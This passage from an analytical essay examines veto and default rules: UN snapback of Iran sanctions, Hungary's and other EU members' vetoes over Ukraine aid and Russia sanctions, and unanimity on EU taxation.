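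It is too early to tell whether the closure has made war more likely. On 10 November the Polisario's leader declared a general mobilisation, and a Moroccan drone reportedly killed a man in a Mauritanian vehicle in the buffer zone. But the analysis on allAfrica also lists a rocket attack in May and a fatal drone strike in June, when the observers were still there. According to the analysis, a direct clash between the two armies is unlikely because Morocco is so much stronger. The clearer effect of the closure is the loss of neutral witnesses who could establish what had happened after each incident.

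### How sanctions on Iran could return without the Council's agreement

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit the programme in a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the EU, and in return the Council would lift the sanctions. The danger for the Western governments was that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto any attempt to impose the sanctions again.

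Snapback was the answer to this. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) sets out the procedure:

1. Any state taking part in the deal can notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president has to.
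3. If the Council does not adopt that draft, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
4. The state that complained can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem is solved.

The second step reverses the effect of the veto, which would normally have let Russia or China protect Iran by blocking sanctions. Because the draft would keep sanctions lifted, any permanent member that wants them back can veto it. France alone could defeat it even if the other 14 members, including Russia and China, voted in favour.

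Russia and China accepted this rule when the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. They could not have lifted the sanctions without American, British and French consent, and the rule had no downside for them unless somebody used it. It was also temporary, because the resolution would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the Council would then stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. Russia's ambassador praised the "reliable filters" for settling disagreements before sanctions returned, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Iran warned that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal, which made snapback risky to use.

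The first attempt to use snapback failed. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the agreed limits. In August 2020 the United States notified the Council that Iran was in breach. It argued that the resolution named it among the states entitled to do this, and that leaving the deal had not changed the resolution. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council's president declined to act on the notification. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government applied them, and President Biden's administration withdrew the claim in early 2021. Although snapback did not require winning a vote, it did require other states to accept that the state starting the process had the right to do so.

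### Britain, France and Germany use the rule

By the summer of 2025 Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%; the deal's limit was 3.67%. In June Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and international inspectors left the country. Snapback was due to expire in October. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was in significant breach.

The three governments offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the inspectors' agency agreed on how to restart inspections, but the three governments did not think the agreement was enough.

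South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required draft. On 19 September only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later the same four supported a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months for diplomacy. Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes needed to pass, so no veto was necessary. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enriching uranium.

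### The dispute over whether the sanctions exist

Britain, France, Germany and the United States say the sanctions are in force and bind every UN member. The three European governments had never left the deal, so they had the right to complain. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned. The resolution did not expire in October 2025, because one of its clauses cancels the expiry if snapback has already happened. In June 2026 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined a statement calling on all states to apply the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

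Russia, China and Iran say that the complaint was void, so the resolution expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended with it. They argue that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves, in particular by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift in October 2023, and had not properly used the deal's procedure for settling disputes. According to Global Issues, China also told the General Assembly in October 2026 that it blamed the United States for abandoning the deal and for attacking Iran twice during negotiations.

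The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans. The test is only what the complaining state "believes", and the resolution encourages but does not require governments to try the dispute procedure first. Russia and China rely on the broader principle that a state can't break an agreement and still claim its benefits. Britain and France had relied on something similar against the United States in 2020. But the United States had openly left the deal by then, whereas the Europeans had stayed in it and accused Iran of much larger breaches than their own. The Europeans' reading is stronger, although Iran can fairly answer that it kept to the limits until a year after the Americans left.

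No court or other body is responsible for settling the question. This was partly deliberate, because anyone with the power to rule on a complaint could also have delayed or rejected it.

### A committee without a chair and a panel without experts

Snapback also restored the committee that had overseen the sanctions and the panel of experts that had investigated breaches. Neither could act without further decisions, which required consensus, so any of the Council's 15 members could block them.

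In April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran, according to The National. By mid-September the Council's members had still not agreed on who would chair its committees that year, and the Iran committee could do no work without a chair. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the panel had therefore been empty for its whole year when its mandate came up for renewal. Without casting a vote, Russia and China had kept it from starting work. On 17 September they vetoed the extension, while Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

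Their refusal was consistent with their legal position, since renewing the panel would have implied that there were sanctions to monitor. Russia also had its own reasons to refuse. The United States says that Iran has exported arms to Russia, and that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. An independent panel could have tested such claims. They now come mostly from the United States, which has been at war with Iran.

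The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said on 1 October that the United States would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, but he did not say how it would work. The panel would have the same weaknesses as the team on North Korea. Russia and China would also regard it as monitoring sanctions that no longer exist, whereas they accept that the sanctions on North Korea are legally in force. On 27 October they voted against even discussing Iran's nuclear programme, but the Council adopted the meeting's agenda by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, in a procedural vote (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)).

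### What an automatic rule can secure

Snapback gave sanctions a legal basis at a time when the Council could not have agreed to impose them. That mattered to governments that apply UN sanctions but not American or European ones. Turkey, for example, froze the assets of listed Iranian companies and officials within days. The EU and Britain restored their own sanctions that the deal had lifted. The prospect of snapback may also have helped keep Iran within the deal's limits in the early years, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the benefits Iran expected.

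The rule could not make Russia stop trading arms with Iran or make Iran readmit inspectors. Britain's ambassador insisted in October 2026 that the sanctions were still binding, but said that losing the panel would make the Council's work on Iran harder (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*).

Better drafting in 2015 could have prevented part of this. The Council could have given the panel a mandate that lasted as long as the sanctions, let the Secretary-General appoint its members, and named a chair who would serve if members failed to choose one. Russia and China would then have had nothing to veto in September 2026. But they might have refused such terms in 2015, and the experts would still have had to work without Russian, Chinese or Iranian help.

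The UN mission in Kosovo has the reverse default. The Council created it in 1999 for an initial year, after which it would continue unless the Council decided otherwise. It is still there because Russia, which does not recognise Kosovo's independence, can veto its closure. But after Kosovo declared independence in 2008, its own institutions took over most of the mission's work. A similar rule would have kept the observers in Western Sahara legally in place in November 2026, though Morocco could still have made their work very difficult.

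An automatic rule also needs the permanent members' consent when the Council adopts it. Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 because they wanted the sanctions lifted and could not be sure that anyone would ever use it. After its use in 2025, they have good reason to refuse the same bargain or to insist that somebody first confirm a breach. Requiring confirmation would make wrongful use less likely, but it would also give them a new chance to block the sanctions.

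## Hungary and European Union support for Ukraine

The European Union's sanctions on Russia also had end dates. Most lapsed after six months unless all 27 governments renewed them, so each renewal gave every government a chance to ask for something in return. Hungary used these chances, and its veto over aid to Ukraine, more than any other member. Viktor Orbán, its prime minister from 2010 to 2026, stayed on good terms with Russia, which supplied most of Hungary's oil and gas. He also had a long dispute with the EU, which was withholding more than €20 billion from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts.

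Orbán argued that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia and that arming Ukraine prolonged the war. These were real disagreements about policy. But he let most of the measures pass in the end, often after getting something for Hungary, so he seems to have used the veto mainly to bargain. The main blocks were these:

| Began | Measure | Blocked by | Delay | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Embargo on Russian oil | Hungary | About four weeks | Exemption for oil arriving by pipeline |
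| Dec 2022 | Loan of €18 billion | Hungary | About a week | Bargain over EU money for Hungary |
| May 2023 | Repayments for arms sent to Ukraine, eventually about €6.6 billion | Hungary | Years | Other members found a partial workaround |
| Dec 2023 | Aid of €50 billion | Hungary | Seven weeks | Pressure from the other 26, and a yearly debate |
| Jun 2025 | 18th package of sanctions | Slovakia | About three weeks | Written assurances about gas |
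| Feb 2026 | Loan of €90 billion | Hungary | Two months | Approval after Orbán lost an election |

### Exemptions and the fund for arms

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed an embargo on Russian oil. Hungary is landlocked, and its main refinery ran largely on Russian crude from the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. Orbán compared the proposal to a nuclear bomb dropped on the Hungarian economy. On 30 May, EU leaders agreed to limit the embargo to oil arriving by sea, which made up about two thirds of the EU's imports from Russia. Germany and Poland promised to stop using the pipeline anyway, so the EU expected to cut its purchases of Russian oil by about 90% within the year.

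The exemption was a modest concession that dealt with a real difficulty. But it had no end date, and by 2024 Hungary was buying a larger share of its crude from Russia than before the invasion. Hungary also made a late demand unrelated to oil. It insisted that the EU take Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, off the draft sanctions list, and the other member states agreed.

That December Hungary blocked an €18 billion EU loan to Ukraine. The other members prepared to guarantee the loan from their national budgets. Within about a week Hungary dropped its veto as part of a deal that also covered a minimum corporate tax and reduced the amount of EU money withheld from Hungary.

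The longest block concerned the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget that partly repays governments for weapons they send to Ukraine. From May 2023 Hungary blocked €500 million from the fund because Ukraine had listed OTP, Hungary's largest bank, as a sponsor of the war. Ukraine took the bank off the list that autumn, but Hungary continued to block the fund, and the unpaid claims grew to about €6.6 billion.

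In 2024 the other governments found another source of money for arms. The Russian central bank assets that the EU had frozen in 2022 were earning large profits for the institutions that held them, and the Council of the EU decided to spend most of these profits on weapons for Ukraine. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, argued that Hungary had no vote on how to spend the profits because it had abstained from the decision to set them aside. The others approved a first €1.4 billion that June, and Hungary challenged this in the EU's courts in 2025. The profits paid for new weapons but not for those that governments had sent early in the war, and these governments were still waiting for repayment.

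### Orbán leaves the room

EU leaders met on 14 December 2023 to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán had said for weeks that he would refuse. He left the room at the suggestion of the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the other 26 leaders approved the talks. They could do so because the European Council decides such matters by consensus, which requires only that no leader present objects.

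Orbán gave up little by leaving. He pointed out afterwards that Hungary would have about 75 more chances to stop Ukraine's accession, because each step in the talks needs unanimity. The talks formally opened in June 2024, but Hungary then refused to let negotiators start on any of the required subjects.

Later the same night Orbán vetoed €50 billion in aid to Ukraine, of which €33 billion was loans and €17 billion grants. The Commission had released €10.2 billion to Hungary the day before the summit, saying Hungary had met the conditions on its courts. The next morning Orbán said Hungary should now get all the money it was owed. This was a clear case of linkage, since the aid to Ukraine had no bearing on whether Hungarian courts were independent. The European Parliament sued the Commission for releasing the €10.2 billion.

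The other leaders prepared to pay Ukraine without Hungary if necessary. Some also talked of using Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which can suspend a member's votes if all the others first agree that it has seriously breached EU values. On 1 February 2024 Orbán accepted the full €50 billion. He had asked for a yearly veto over the next payment but got a yearly debate without a vote. Other governments had learned that Hungary would settle for little when they had a credible plan to go ahead without it.

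### Sanctions renewals and Slovakia's objection to a gas ban

Hungary had a stronger position on sanctions renewals, because the sanctions would end if the governments failed to agree. In January 2025, after Ukraine stopped carrying Russian gas through its territory, Orbán threatened to let the economic sanctions lapse. He gave way in return for a Commission statement on energy security. In March he demanded that the EU remove several people from its list of sanctioned Russians, and the other governments agreed to remove four.

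Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, used a similar tactic that summer. The Commission wanted to end all imports of Russian gas by the end of 2027, and had proposed this as a trade and energy law, which Slovakia could not veto because it needed only a qualified majority. Fico instead blocked the EU's 18th package of sanctions, which needed unanimity. He lifted the block on 17 July, after the Commission gave him written assurances about gas prices and supply. Governments adopted the gas ban in January 2026, although Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. When the EU moves one subject to majority voting, a government that loses its veto there can still use its vetoes on other subjects.

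### Greece on China and Cyprus on Belarus

Smaller members had used the foreign policy veto in similar ways before the war. In June 2017 Greece blocked an EU statement to the UN Human Rights Council criticising China's human rights record, calling the statement unconstructive. It was the first time the EU had failed to agree on its statement about China there. The Chinese state company COSCO had bought control of the Greek port of Piraeus a year earlier. Greece denied any connection, and there is no evidence of an explicit bargain, but a government can avoid offending a large investor without one.

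After a fraudulent presidential election in Belarus in August 2020, EU governments agreed to impose sanctions on the officials responsible. Cyprus supported the sanctions but openly refused to approve them until the EU also acted against Turkey, which was drilling for gas in waters that Cyprus claims. The other governments gave way only in part, warning Turkey at a summit that it might face sanctions. Cyprus then let the EU list 40 Belarusian officials on 2 October. Britain and Canada had imposed their own sanctions three days earlier.

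*Germany time to step up*, from the American think tank CEPA, argues that few people would defend letting a country the size of Cyprus overrule 26 others. But Cyprus used its veto because it was small and had few other ways to make larger members pay attention to its dispute with Turkey, which concerned its own waters. Its behaviour is easier to defend than Hungary's demands for money, although the delay hurt Belarusians who had nothing to do with Turkey.

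### How the other members went ahead without Hungary

In March 2025, when Orbán refused to sign the usual joint conclusions on Ukraine, the other 26 leaders began issuing their own statements. They needed no legal basis because political statements are not binding. The statements showed where the 26 governments stood but did not release money or renew sanctions.

A much more important workaround applied to about €210 billion in Russian central bank assets, most of it held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The freeze on these assets had depended on the six-monthly sanctions renewals, so a single veto could have allowed Russia to withdraw the money. On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU banned their return to Russia under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council take measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified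 majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban, which does not need renewing every six months.

Orbán called the decision unlawful, and there were reasonable legal arguments on both sides. Governments had used Article 122 for emergencies such as the energy crisis of 2022, but it was not designed to replace a foreign policy sanction. The Commission argued that giving Russia the money during the war would seriously damage the EU's own economy. That is plausible, but a government could make a similar argument about many sanctions, and if the Council accepted it every time, the treaty's unanimity rule would have little effect.

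### Why Hungary could still block the €90 billion loan

A week later EU leaders discussed using the Russian assets to back a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium feared that Russia would sue and that Belgium would have to pay most of the bill. The other members could perhaps have outvoted Belgium, but chose not to. Instead, the leaders agreed on 19 December that the EU would borrow €90 billion on the financial markets to cover Ukraine's needs in 2026 and 2027. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed not to block the loan if it cost them nothing, so the other 24 members used enhanced cooperation.

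Enhanced cooperation allowed the 24 to create the loan without Hungary, but they also wanted the EU budget to guarantee it to keep the interest rate low. The guarantee would come from the budget's headroom, the gap between the most the EU can collect from its members and what it plans to spend. The regulation on the EU's long-term budget did not allow this for Ukraine, and changing it requires all 27 members to agree, so the 24 could not do so on their own. International Policy Digest's *The Veto That Threatens Europe's Future* lists the long-term budget and borrowing among the decisions that a single government can stop.

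Orbán had accepted this plan in December. In late January 2026 oil stopped flowing to Hungary through the Druzhba pipeline after a Russian attack damaged the Ukrainian section. Hungary accused Ukraine of delaying the repairs on purpose, which Ukraine denied. In February Hungary refused to approve the budget change until the oil flowed again. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, calls the crisis that followed unprecedented because the leaders had personally approved the loan.

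Hungary had a legitimate interest in the pipeline, its main source of oil. But it could import oil by sea through Croatia, and Ukraine needed the loan to pay for its defence and public services. Orbán was also facing an election, in which he campaigned against paying for the war. The 24 member states could have guaranteed the loan from their own budgets, as the member states other than Hungary had prepared to do in 2022, but this would have taken longer and required votes in several national parliaments.

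Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026. Nadi, Finn and Kirjas (2026), writing for the European Liberal Forum, report that the Council approved the loan on 23 April, while he was still in office as caretaker, but they reject the idea that this was a breakthrough. By mid-October the EU had paid out nearly €16 billion of the loan's defence portion, according to Infostart's *Kényszerzubbonyt emlegetett Von der Leyen* (2026), and Ukraine needed another €70 billion for 2027.

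### Other governments use their vetoes after Orbán

Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, kept some of his predecessor's objections. In October 2026 he told his diplomats to stop obstructing procedural steps towards opening new areas of Ukraine's membership talks, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. But full Hungarian support depended on a Ukrainian law giving national minorities more rights in education. Ukraine has a Hungarian minority, and respect for minorities is a condition of EU membership, so this demand was much more closely related to the decision at stake than Orbán's demands had usually been.

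Sanctions became easier to renew at first. In June 2026 governments extended the economic sanctions for a year instead of six months for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026).

New sanctions were harder. The Commission proposed a 21st package in June, and governments agreed on it only on 23 July. By then nearly a third of the member states had threatened to veto it, as Європейська правда's *Які країни та чому блокували 21-й пакет санкцій* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the bargaining, reported. These were their main objections:

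| Governments | Objection | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, Italy | Listing Patriarch Kirill | The others dropped him from the list |
| France, Italy and other coastal states | Entry ban on Russians who had fought in Ukraine | Only a stated intention to ban them later |
| Germany, the Netherlands, France, Poland | Limits on Russian fish | The others dropped the limits |
| Austria | Losses of the bank Raiffeisen in Russia | A promise |
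| Greece | Ban on shipping Russian liquefied gas to other countries | Exemption for contracts signed before the 2022 invasion |

Greece held out until the last day, with the reasonable argument that tankers from other countries would take over the trade, so Greek shipowners would lose business while Russia went on exporting, according to ČT24's *Zástupci zemí EU podpořili další sankce proti Rusku. Řecko ustoupilo*. The package still included 94 financial institutions. But diplomats said it was much milder than the Commission's draft, according to Topky.sk's *Členské štáty EÚ sa dohodli na 21. balíku sankcií proti Rusku*.

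Hungary had not been the only obstacle. Bulgaria and Italy protected the same patriarch that Orbán had protected in 2022, and other governments may have kept quiet in earlier years because they could rely on Hungary to object. Other governments had also defended their own industries while Orbán was in power. Belgium, for example, kept Russian diamonds out of the sanctions until the end of 2023. But most of the objections in July 2026 concerned harm from the package itself. A government that asks for changes to a measure that would hurt its own shipowners is using unanimity as its supporters usually say it should be used. Orbán's demands for unrelated money were much harder to justify.

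### The letter of eleven governments

On 1 September 2026 Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) revealed a letter to Kaja Kallas, who had succeeded Borrell as foreign policy chief. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden had signed it. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) lists its five principles:

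1. Governments should cooperate sincerely and show each other solidarity.
2. They should use constructive abstention more often instead of a veto.
3. They should not link foreign policy decisions to "substantially unrelated" issues.
4. They should explore the treaty's options for moving from unanimity to qualified majority.
5. A government that blocks such a move should give "substantiated vital reasons".

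The signatories called the culture of consensus an important source of the EU's legitimacy but warned that if it kept the EU from acting, "we will have legitimacy but no strength", according to *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* in Hürriyet Daily News.

The third principle describes what Hungary did with the €90 billion loan. But nobody has the job of ruling on whether two issues are unrelated. Cyprus, for example, would probably have said in 2020 that sanctions on Belarus and on Turkey both concerned whether the EU defends its principles consistently. The UN Charter's duty to abstain has the same weakness.

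The eleven could not have made the change even if it had required only a qualified majority. Together they have a little over 60% of the EU's population, but they would need at least four more states. None of the three Baltic states signed, although they are among Ukraine's strongest supporters.

EU foreign ministers met in Ireland the next day and discussed the veto. Petar Tanev, an expert on European politics, told The Insider, a Russian news site in exile, that the letter was an attempt to stop governments from using the veto as "diplomatic currency". He expected blocking to become more politically damaging before the voting rule itself changed. The letter's supporters also worried that time was short, because the far-right politician Marine Le Pen might win the French presidency in 2027. In April, Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, had argued for similar reasons that the EU should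 use the passerelle clause for foreign policy at once, before another government copied Orbán.

### France and Luxembourg remove two billionaires from the list

Two of the signatories soon threatened vetoes themselves. The EU's asset freezes and travel bans on nearly 3,000 people and organisations were due to expire on 15 September 2026. France, together with Slovakia, wanted to take the Russian-Uzbek billionaire Alisher Usmanov off the sanctions list, as Hungary had tried to do as early as 2022. Luxembourg wanted to remove the Russian banker Mikhail Fridman. The ambassadors could not agree, so they extended the sanctions for a week.

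France cited national security without elaborating. According to Boursorama's *L'UE épargne deux oligarques russes, mais sauve in extremis ses sanctions* (2026), a diplomat said that France was pursuing a prisoner deal involving French citizens held in Azerbaijan, but France never confirmed this. Fridman had begun arbitration against Luxembourg, demanding €15 billion over the sanctions. If the account of the prisoner deal is right, France linked the sanctions to an unrelated matter three weeks after signing a letter against doing so. France may well have had a humane reason, but Orbán's government could also claim to be protecting its own citizens.

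Latvia opposed the removals longer than any other country. Its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, agreed to abstain, calling it a choice between a bad solution and a much worse one. He said France had agreed to open talks on extending its nuclear deterrence to Latvia. Belgium also abstained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026).

The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026) reported that governments agreed to remove the two names in exchange for extending the other listings by 36 months, to 22 September 2029. The longer extension probably outweighs the loss of the two listings. A government that wants to take someone off the list in the next three years will have to persuade all 26 others, whereas until September it only had to threaten to let the whole list lapse. But the Kremlin immediately called for the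 EU to free all Russian businessmen from sanctions, and another diplomat complained that the deal had shown that blackmail works.

### The case for unanimity

In August, Michael Thoma (2026) argued in *Europe's Foreign Policy Veto Is Not a Flaw*, first published by The European Conservative, that governments' own behaviour explains why the veto survives. Germany's foreign minister was campaigning to abolish unanimity, yet in June its chancellor had said his government rejected trade measures the EU was considering against Israel. Thoma draws on the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, who in the 1960s distinguished "low politics", such as tariffs and technical standards, from the "high politics" of security and foreign relations. Governments are willing to be outvoted on tariffs because they can measure and trade concessions, but they find it much harder to let a majority decide whom to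 treat as an enemy.

The distinction explains a good deal, but the EU's response to the war only partly fits it. EU governments treated the ban on Russian gas as a trade and energy matter and the freeze on Russia's central bank assets as an economic one. They passed both by qualified majority, although both were high politics.

Small states have a more practical reason to keep the veto. Germany, France, Italy and Spain have nearly 58% of the EU's population, while Malta has about 0.1%. *Foreign Policy Veto Power on the Chopping Block*, an undated article in The European Conservative, argues that small members would lose their voice on security without unanimity, and that no promised safety net would protect them as well. Nadi and his co-authors suggest a "pooled veto", which would preserve safeguards for national interests but stop a single government from blocking the rest. A pooled veto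 would not help a state that is the only one facing a particular danger, as Cyprus was with Turkey.

But the veto protected Latvia less than it protected France. Latvia could have vetoed the compromise in September, but that would have ended sanctions it badly wanted. France also wanted the sanctions, yet the other governments had to take its threat seriously. Under majority voting, France and Luxembourg could not have held up the renewal alone, and Latvia might have kept both men on the list. Unanimity helps a small state when it prefers the default to the proposal, but majority voting is safer for it when it fears the default more than larger members do.

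Supporters of unanimity also argue that governments carry out decisions more faithfully when they have agreed to them. This matters for sanctions because the EU depends on national customs offices, banks and courts to enforce them. In September 2015 the EU decided by qualified majority to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other members. Hungary voted against the decision and took none. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken the law, but only after the scheme had ended. The majority decision to freeze the Russian assets was easier to carry out because almost none of them were in Hungary or Slovakia.

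Governments do not always cooperate with measures they have voted for. Orbán's government repeatedly voted for sanctions on Russia while campaigning against them at home. Still, majority voting would probably work better for measures that a few willing states can carry out, such as freezing money held on their territory, than for a trade ban that every member's customs officers must enforce.

EUalive's *CFSP* (2026) argues that the veto is only a symptom of deeper differences between member states' economies and interests. Abolishing it would not make Greece less dependent on shipping or Hungary less dependent on Russian oil. This is true, but the voting rule determines whether such differences lead to an exemption for one state or block the measure for everyone.

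### Majority voting and new members

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed more majority voting, including on sanctions and most steps in membership talks. It wants to use the passerelle clauses, but invoking them requires unanimity and the EU has never done so, according to E15's *Už žádný další Orbán. Brusel chce kvůli potížistům osekat právo veta*. Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Internal Reforms For EU Enlargement* (2026) reports that member states remain sceptical about giving up their foreign policy vetoes. In November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was still urging governments to use the tools already in the treaties, according to Antena 3's *Ursula von der Leyen își dorește o Uniune mai mare*.

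The Commission may have more success with countries that have not joined yet. It wants their accession treaties to prevent them from vetoing some of the decisions on admitting the next candidates. For the first 15 years after they join, the EU could also suspend their voting rights over serious breaches of democratic standards without the unanimity that Article 7 requires. Every current member would have to ratify such a treaty, but none would be giving up its own veto. Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine want to join badly enough that they may accept these terms, much as smaller states accepted the great powers' veto in 1945.

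## European Union taxation

EU decisions on taxation also need unanimity. If a tax proposal fails, each country keeps its existing taxes, so a veto favours governments that gain from the present rules. They can usually wait, because most tax laws have no end date, unlike the sanctions on Russia, whose end date forced governments to bargain.

These five proposals all met long resistance:

| Proposal | Dates | Main objectors | Their interest | Status |
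|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on savings income | 1989, 1998 | Luxembourg, Austria, Belgium, Britain | Bank secrecy; London's bond market | Adopted in 2003, replaced by wider rules in 2015 |
| Common corporate tax base | 2011, 2016, 2023 | Ireland, and at times Britain, the Netherlands, Malta and Sweden | Attracting multinationals; national control | First two versions dropped, third not agreed |
| Financial transaction tax | 2011, 2013 | Britain and Sweden, then the participants themselves | Keeping financial business | Commission intends to withdraw it |
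| Digital services tax | 2018 | Ireland, Sweden, Denmark, Finland | Hosting or exporting digital services | Never adopted; several national taxes instead |
| Revised energy taxes | 2011, 2021 | Cyprus, Malta, Greece and others | Cheap transport and heating | First version withdrawn; no agreement on the second in November 2025 |

### Savings income and bank secrecy

In the 1980s EU residents could avoid tax on interest by keeping their savings in another member state, because banks there did not report the interest to the savers' home tax office. In 1989 the Commission proposed that every member state deduct at least 15% from interest payments. Luxembourg, whose banks attracted depositors from neighbouring countries, opposed this. When the Commission tried again in 1998, Britain objected that the tax would drive international bond trading out of London.

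Governments adopted a different scheme in June 2003. Banks in most countries would report interest to the saver's home country. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could keep their bank secrecy for the time being if they taxed the interest and passed three quarters of the tax to the home country. Italy had delayed the agreement to get better terms for dairy farmers who owed fines for exceeding EU milk quotas, an early case of linkage.

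The scheme covered little beyond interest paid directly to individuals, so savers could escape it by using trusts or other investments. In 2008 the Commission proposed to close these gaps, but Luxembourg and Austria blocked the change for nearly six years. They argued that the money would move to Switzerland unless Switzerland accepted the same rules. The worry was reasonable, although the delay also benefited their own banks.

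The pressure that ended the block came largely from the United States. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers' accounts. Under a 2011 EU directive, a member state that shared such information with an outside country could not refuse to share it with other members. Luxembourg therefore had little left to protect. In December 2014 EU governments agreed to exchange data on most financial accounts automatically, and a year later they repealed the savings directive because the new rules covered more.

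### A common way to calculate company profits

The Commission proposed a common consolidated corporate tax base in 2011. A multinational group would calculate its EU profits once, under a single set of rules. A formula based on sales, staff and assets would then divide the total among member states, and each would tax its share at its own rate. Ireland stood to lose, because multinationals report much more profit there than their Irish staff and sales would justify. Britain, the Netherlands, Malta and Sweden also objected, partly over national control.

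In 2016 the Commission split the plan in two, so that governments could agree on how to calculate profits before deciding how to share them. Governments still did not agree, and in 2023 the Commission replaced both texts with a new proposal, BEFIT, which would at first divide a group's profits according to where it had recently reported them. Low-tax countries would lose less under this rule, but the proposal would also abandon much of the plan's original purpose. Governments had not agreed on BEFIT by October 2025.

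### A tax on digital companies

In March 2018 the Commission proposed a 3% tax on revenue from online advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of users' data. It would have applied to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and EU revenue from these services above €50 million. The Commission meant the tax to last only until countries agreed on new international rules.

Ireland hosted the European headquarters of several American technology companies. The Nordic governments objected to taxing sales where customers live, because small exporting countries would lose if others applied that principle more widely. Germany worried that the United States would retaliate against its carmakers. In March 2019 Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden rejected even a version of the tax that covered only advertising.

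After the vetoes, France, Italy, Spain and Austria introduced their own digital taxes. The taxed companies then had to follow different national rules, and the United States could threaten each country with tariffs separately.

### Energy and tobacco

The EU's minimum energy taxes date from 2003. Most depend on the volume of fuel, regardless of how much it pollutes. In 2011 the Commission proposed taking carbon dioxide emissions into account, but governments weakened the proposal so much that it risked working against its purpose, and the Commission withdrew it.

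A new proposal in July 2021 would have taxed fuels by energy content and environmental performance, and ended the full exemption for fuel used by aircraft and ships within the EU. Agence Europe's *Disagreement between EU Member States on energy taxation persists* reported in December 2024 that Cyprus, Malta, Greece and, less strongly, Ireland wanted to keep the exemption because they depend on air and sea transport. VATCalc's *EU to reform tax on energy to hit net zero emissions* named Spain and Germany among the governments that opposed a long exemption. Either side could block the text, and concessions to one risked losing the other.

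By November 2025 the governments had been negotiating for more than four years. According to the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Directive restructuring the Union framework for the taxation of energy* (2025), most agreed that the 2003 rules were out of date. The latest compromise delayed the full rates on natural gas until after 2042 and capped increases for inflation at 8%. A few governments still rejected any increase for inflation, or even a 2035 review of the aviation and shipping exemption. The ministers discussed the text on 13 November but did not agree on it (EY, 2025).

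In July 2026 the Commission tried a partial way around the veto by proposing, as energy law, that no country tax electricity more heavily than natural gas. Energy law needs only a qualified majority. Many governments replied that the proposal was a tax measure and needed unanimity, according to EconoTimes' *EU States Dispute Tax Basis, Seek More Say Over Grid Tariffs* (2026). They have a good case, because the treaty's energy article requires unanimity for measures "primarily of a fiscal nature". Energy ministers were due to discuss the proposal again on 10 December 2026.

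A similar workaround had succeeded in 2022, when governments used Article 122, the emergency clause they later used to freeze Russia's assets, to impose a levy of at least 33% on the exceptional profits of fossil fuel companies. They called the levy a temporary "solidarity contribution" and adopted it by qualified majority. In October 2026, after the war with Iran raised energy prices again, finance ministers began discussing a new tax on such profits, according to Eunews' *EU begins talks on taxing energy companies’ windfall profits* (2026).

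The most recent block came on 9 November 2026, when Malta refused a revision of tobacco taxes that the other 26 governments supported. The revision would have raised the minimum duty from €90 per 1,000 cigarettes to €200 by 2032 and set the first EU minimum taxes on e-cigarettes. Malta said the rates and the method of adjusting them ignored differences in national price levels, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Malta Blocks EU Tobacco Tax Overhaul in Brussels* (2026).

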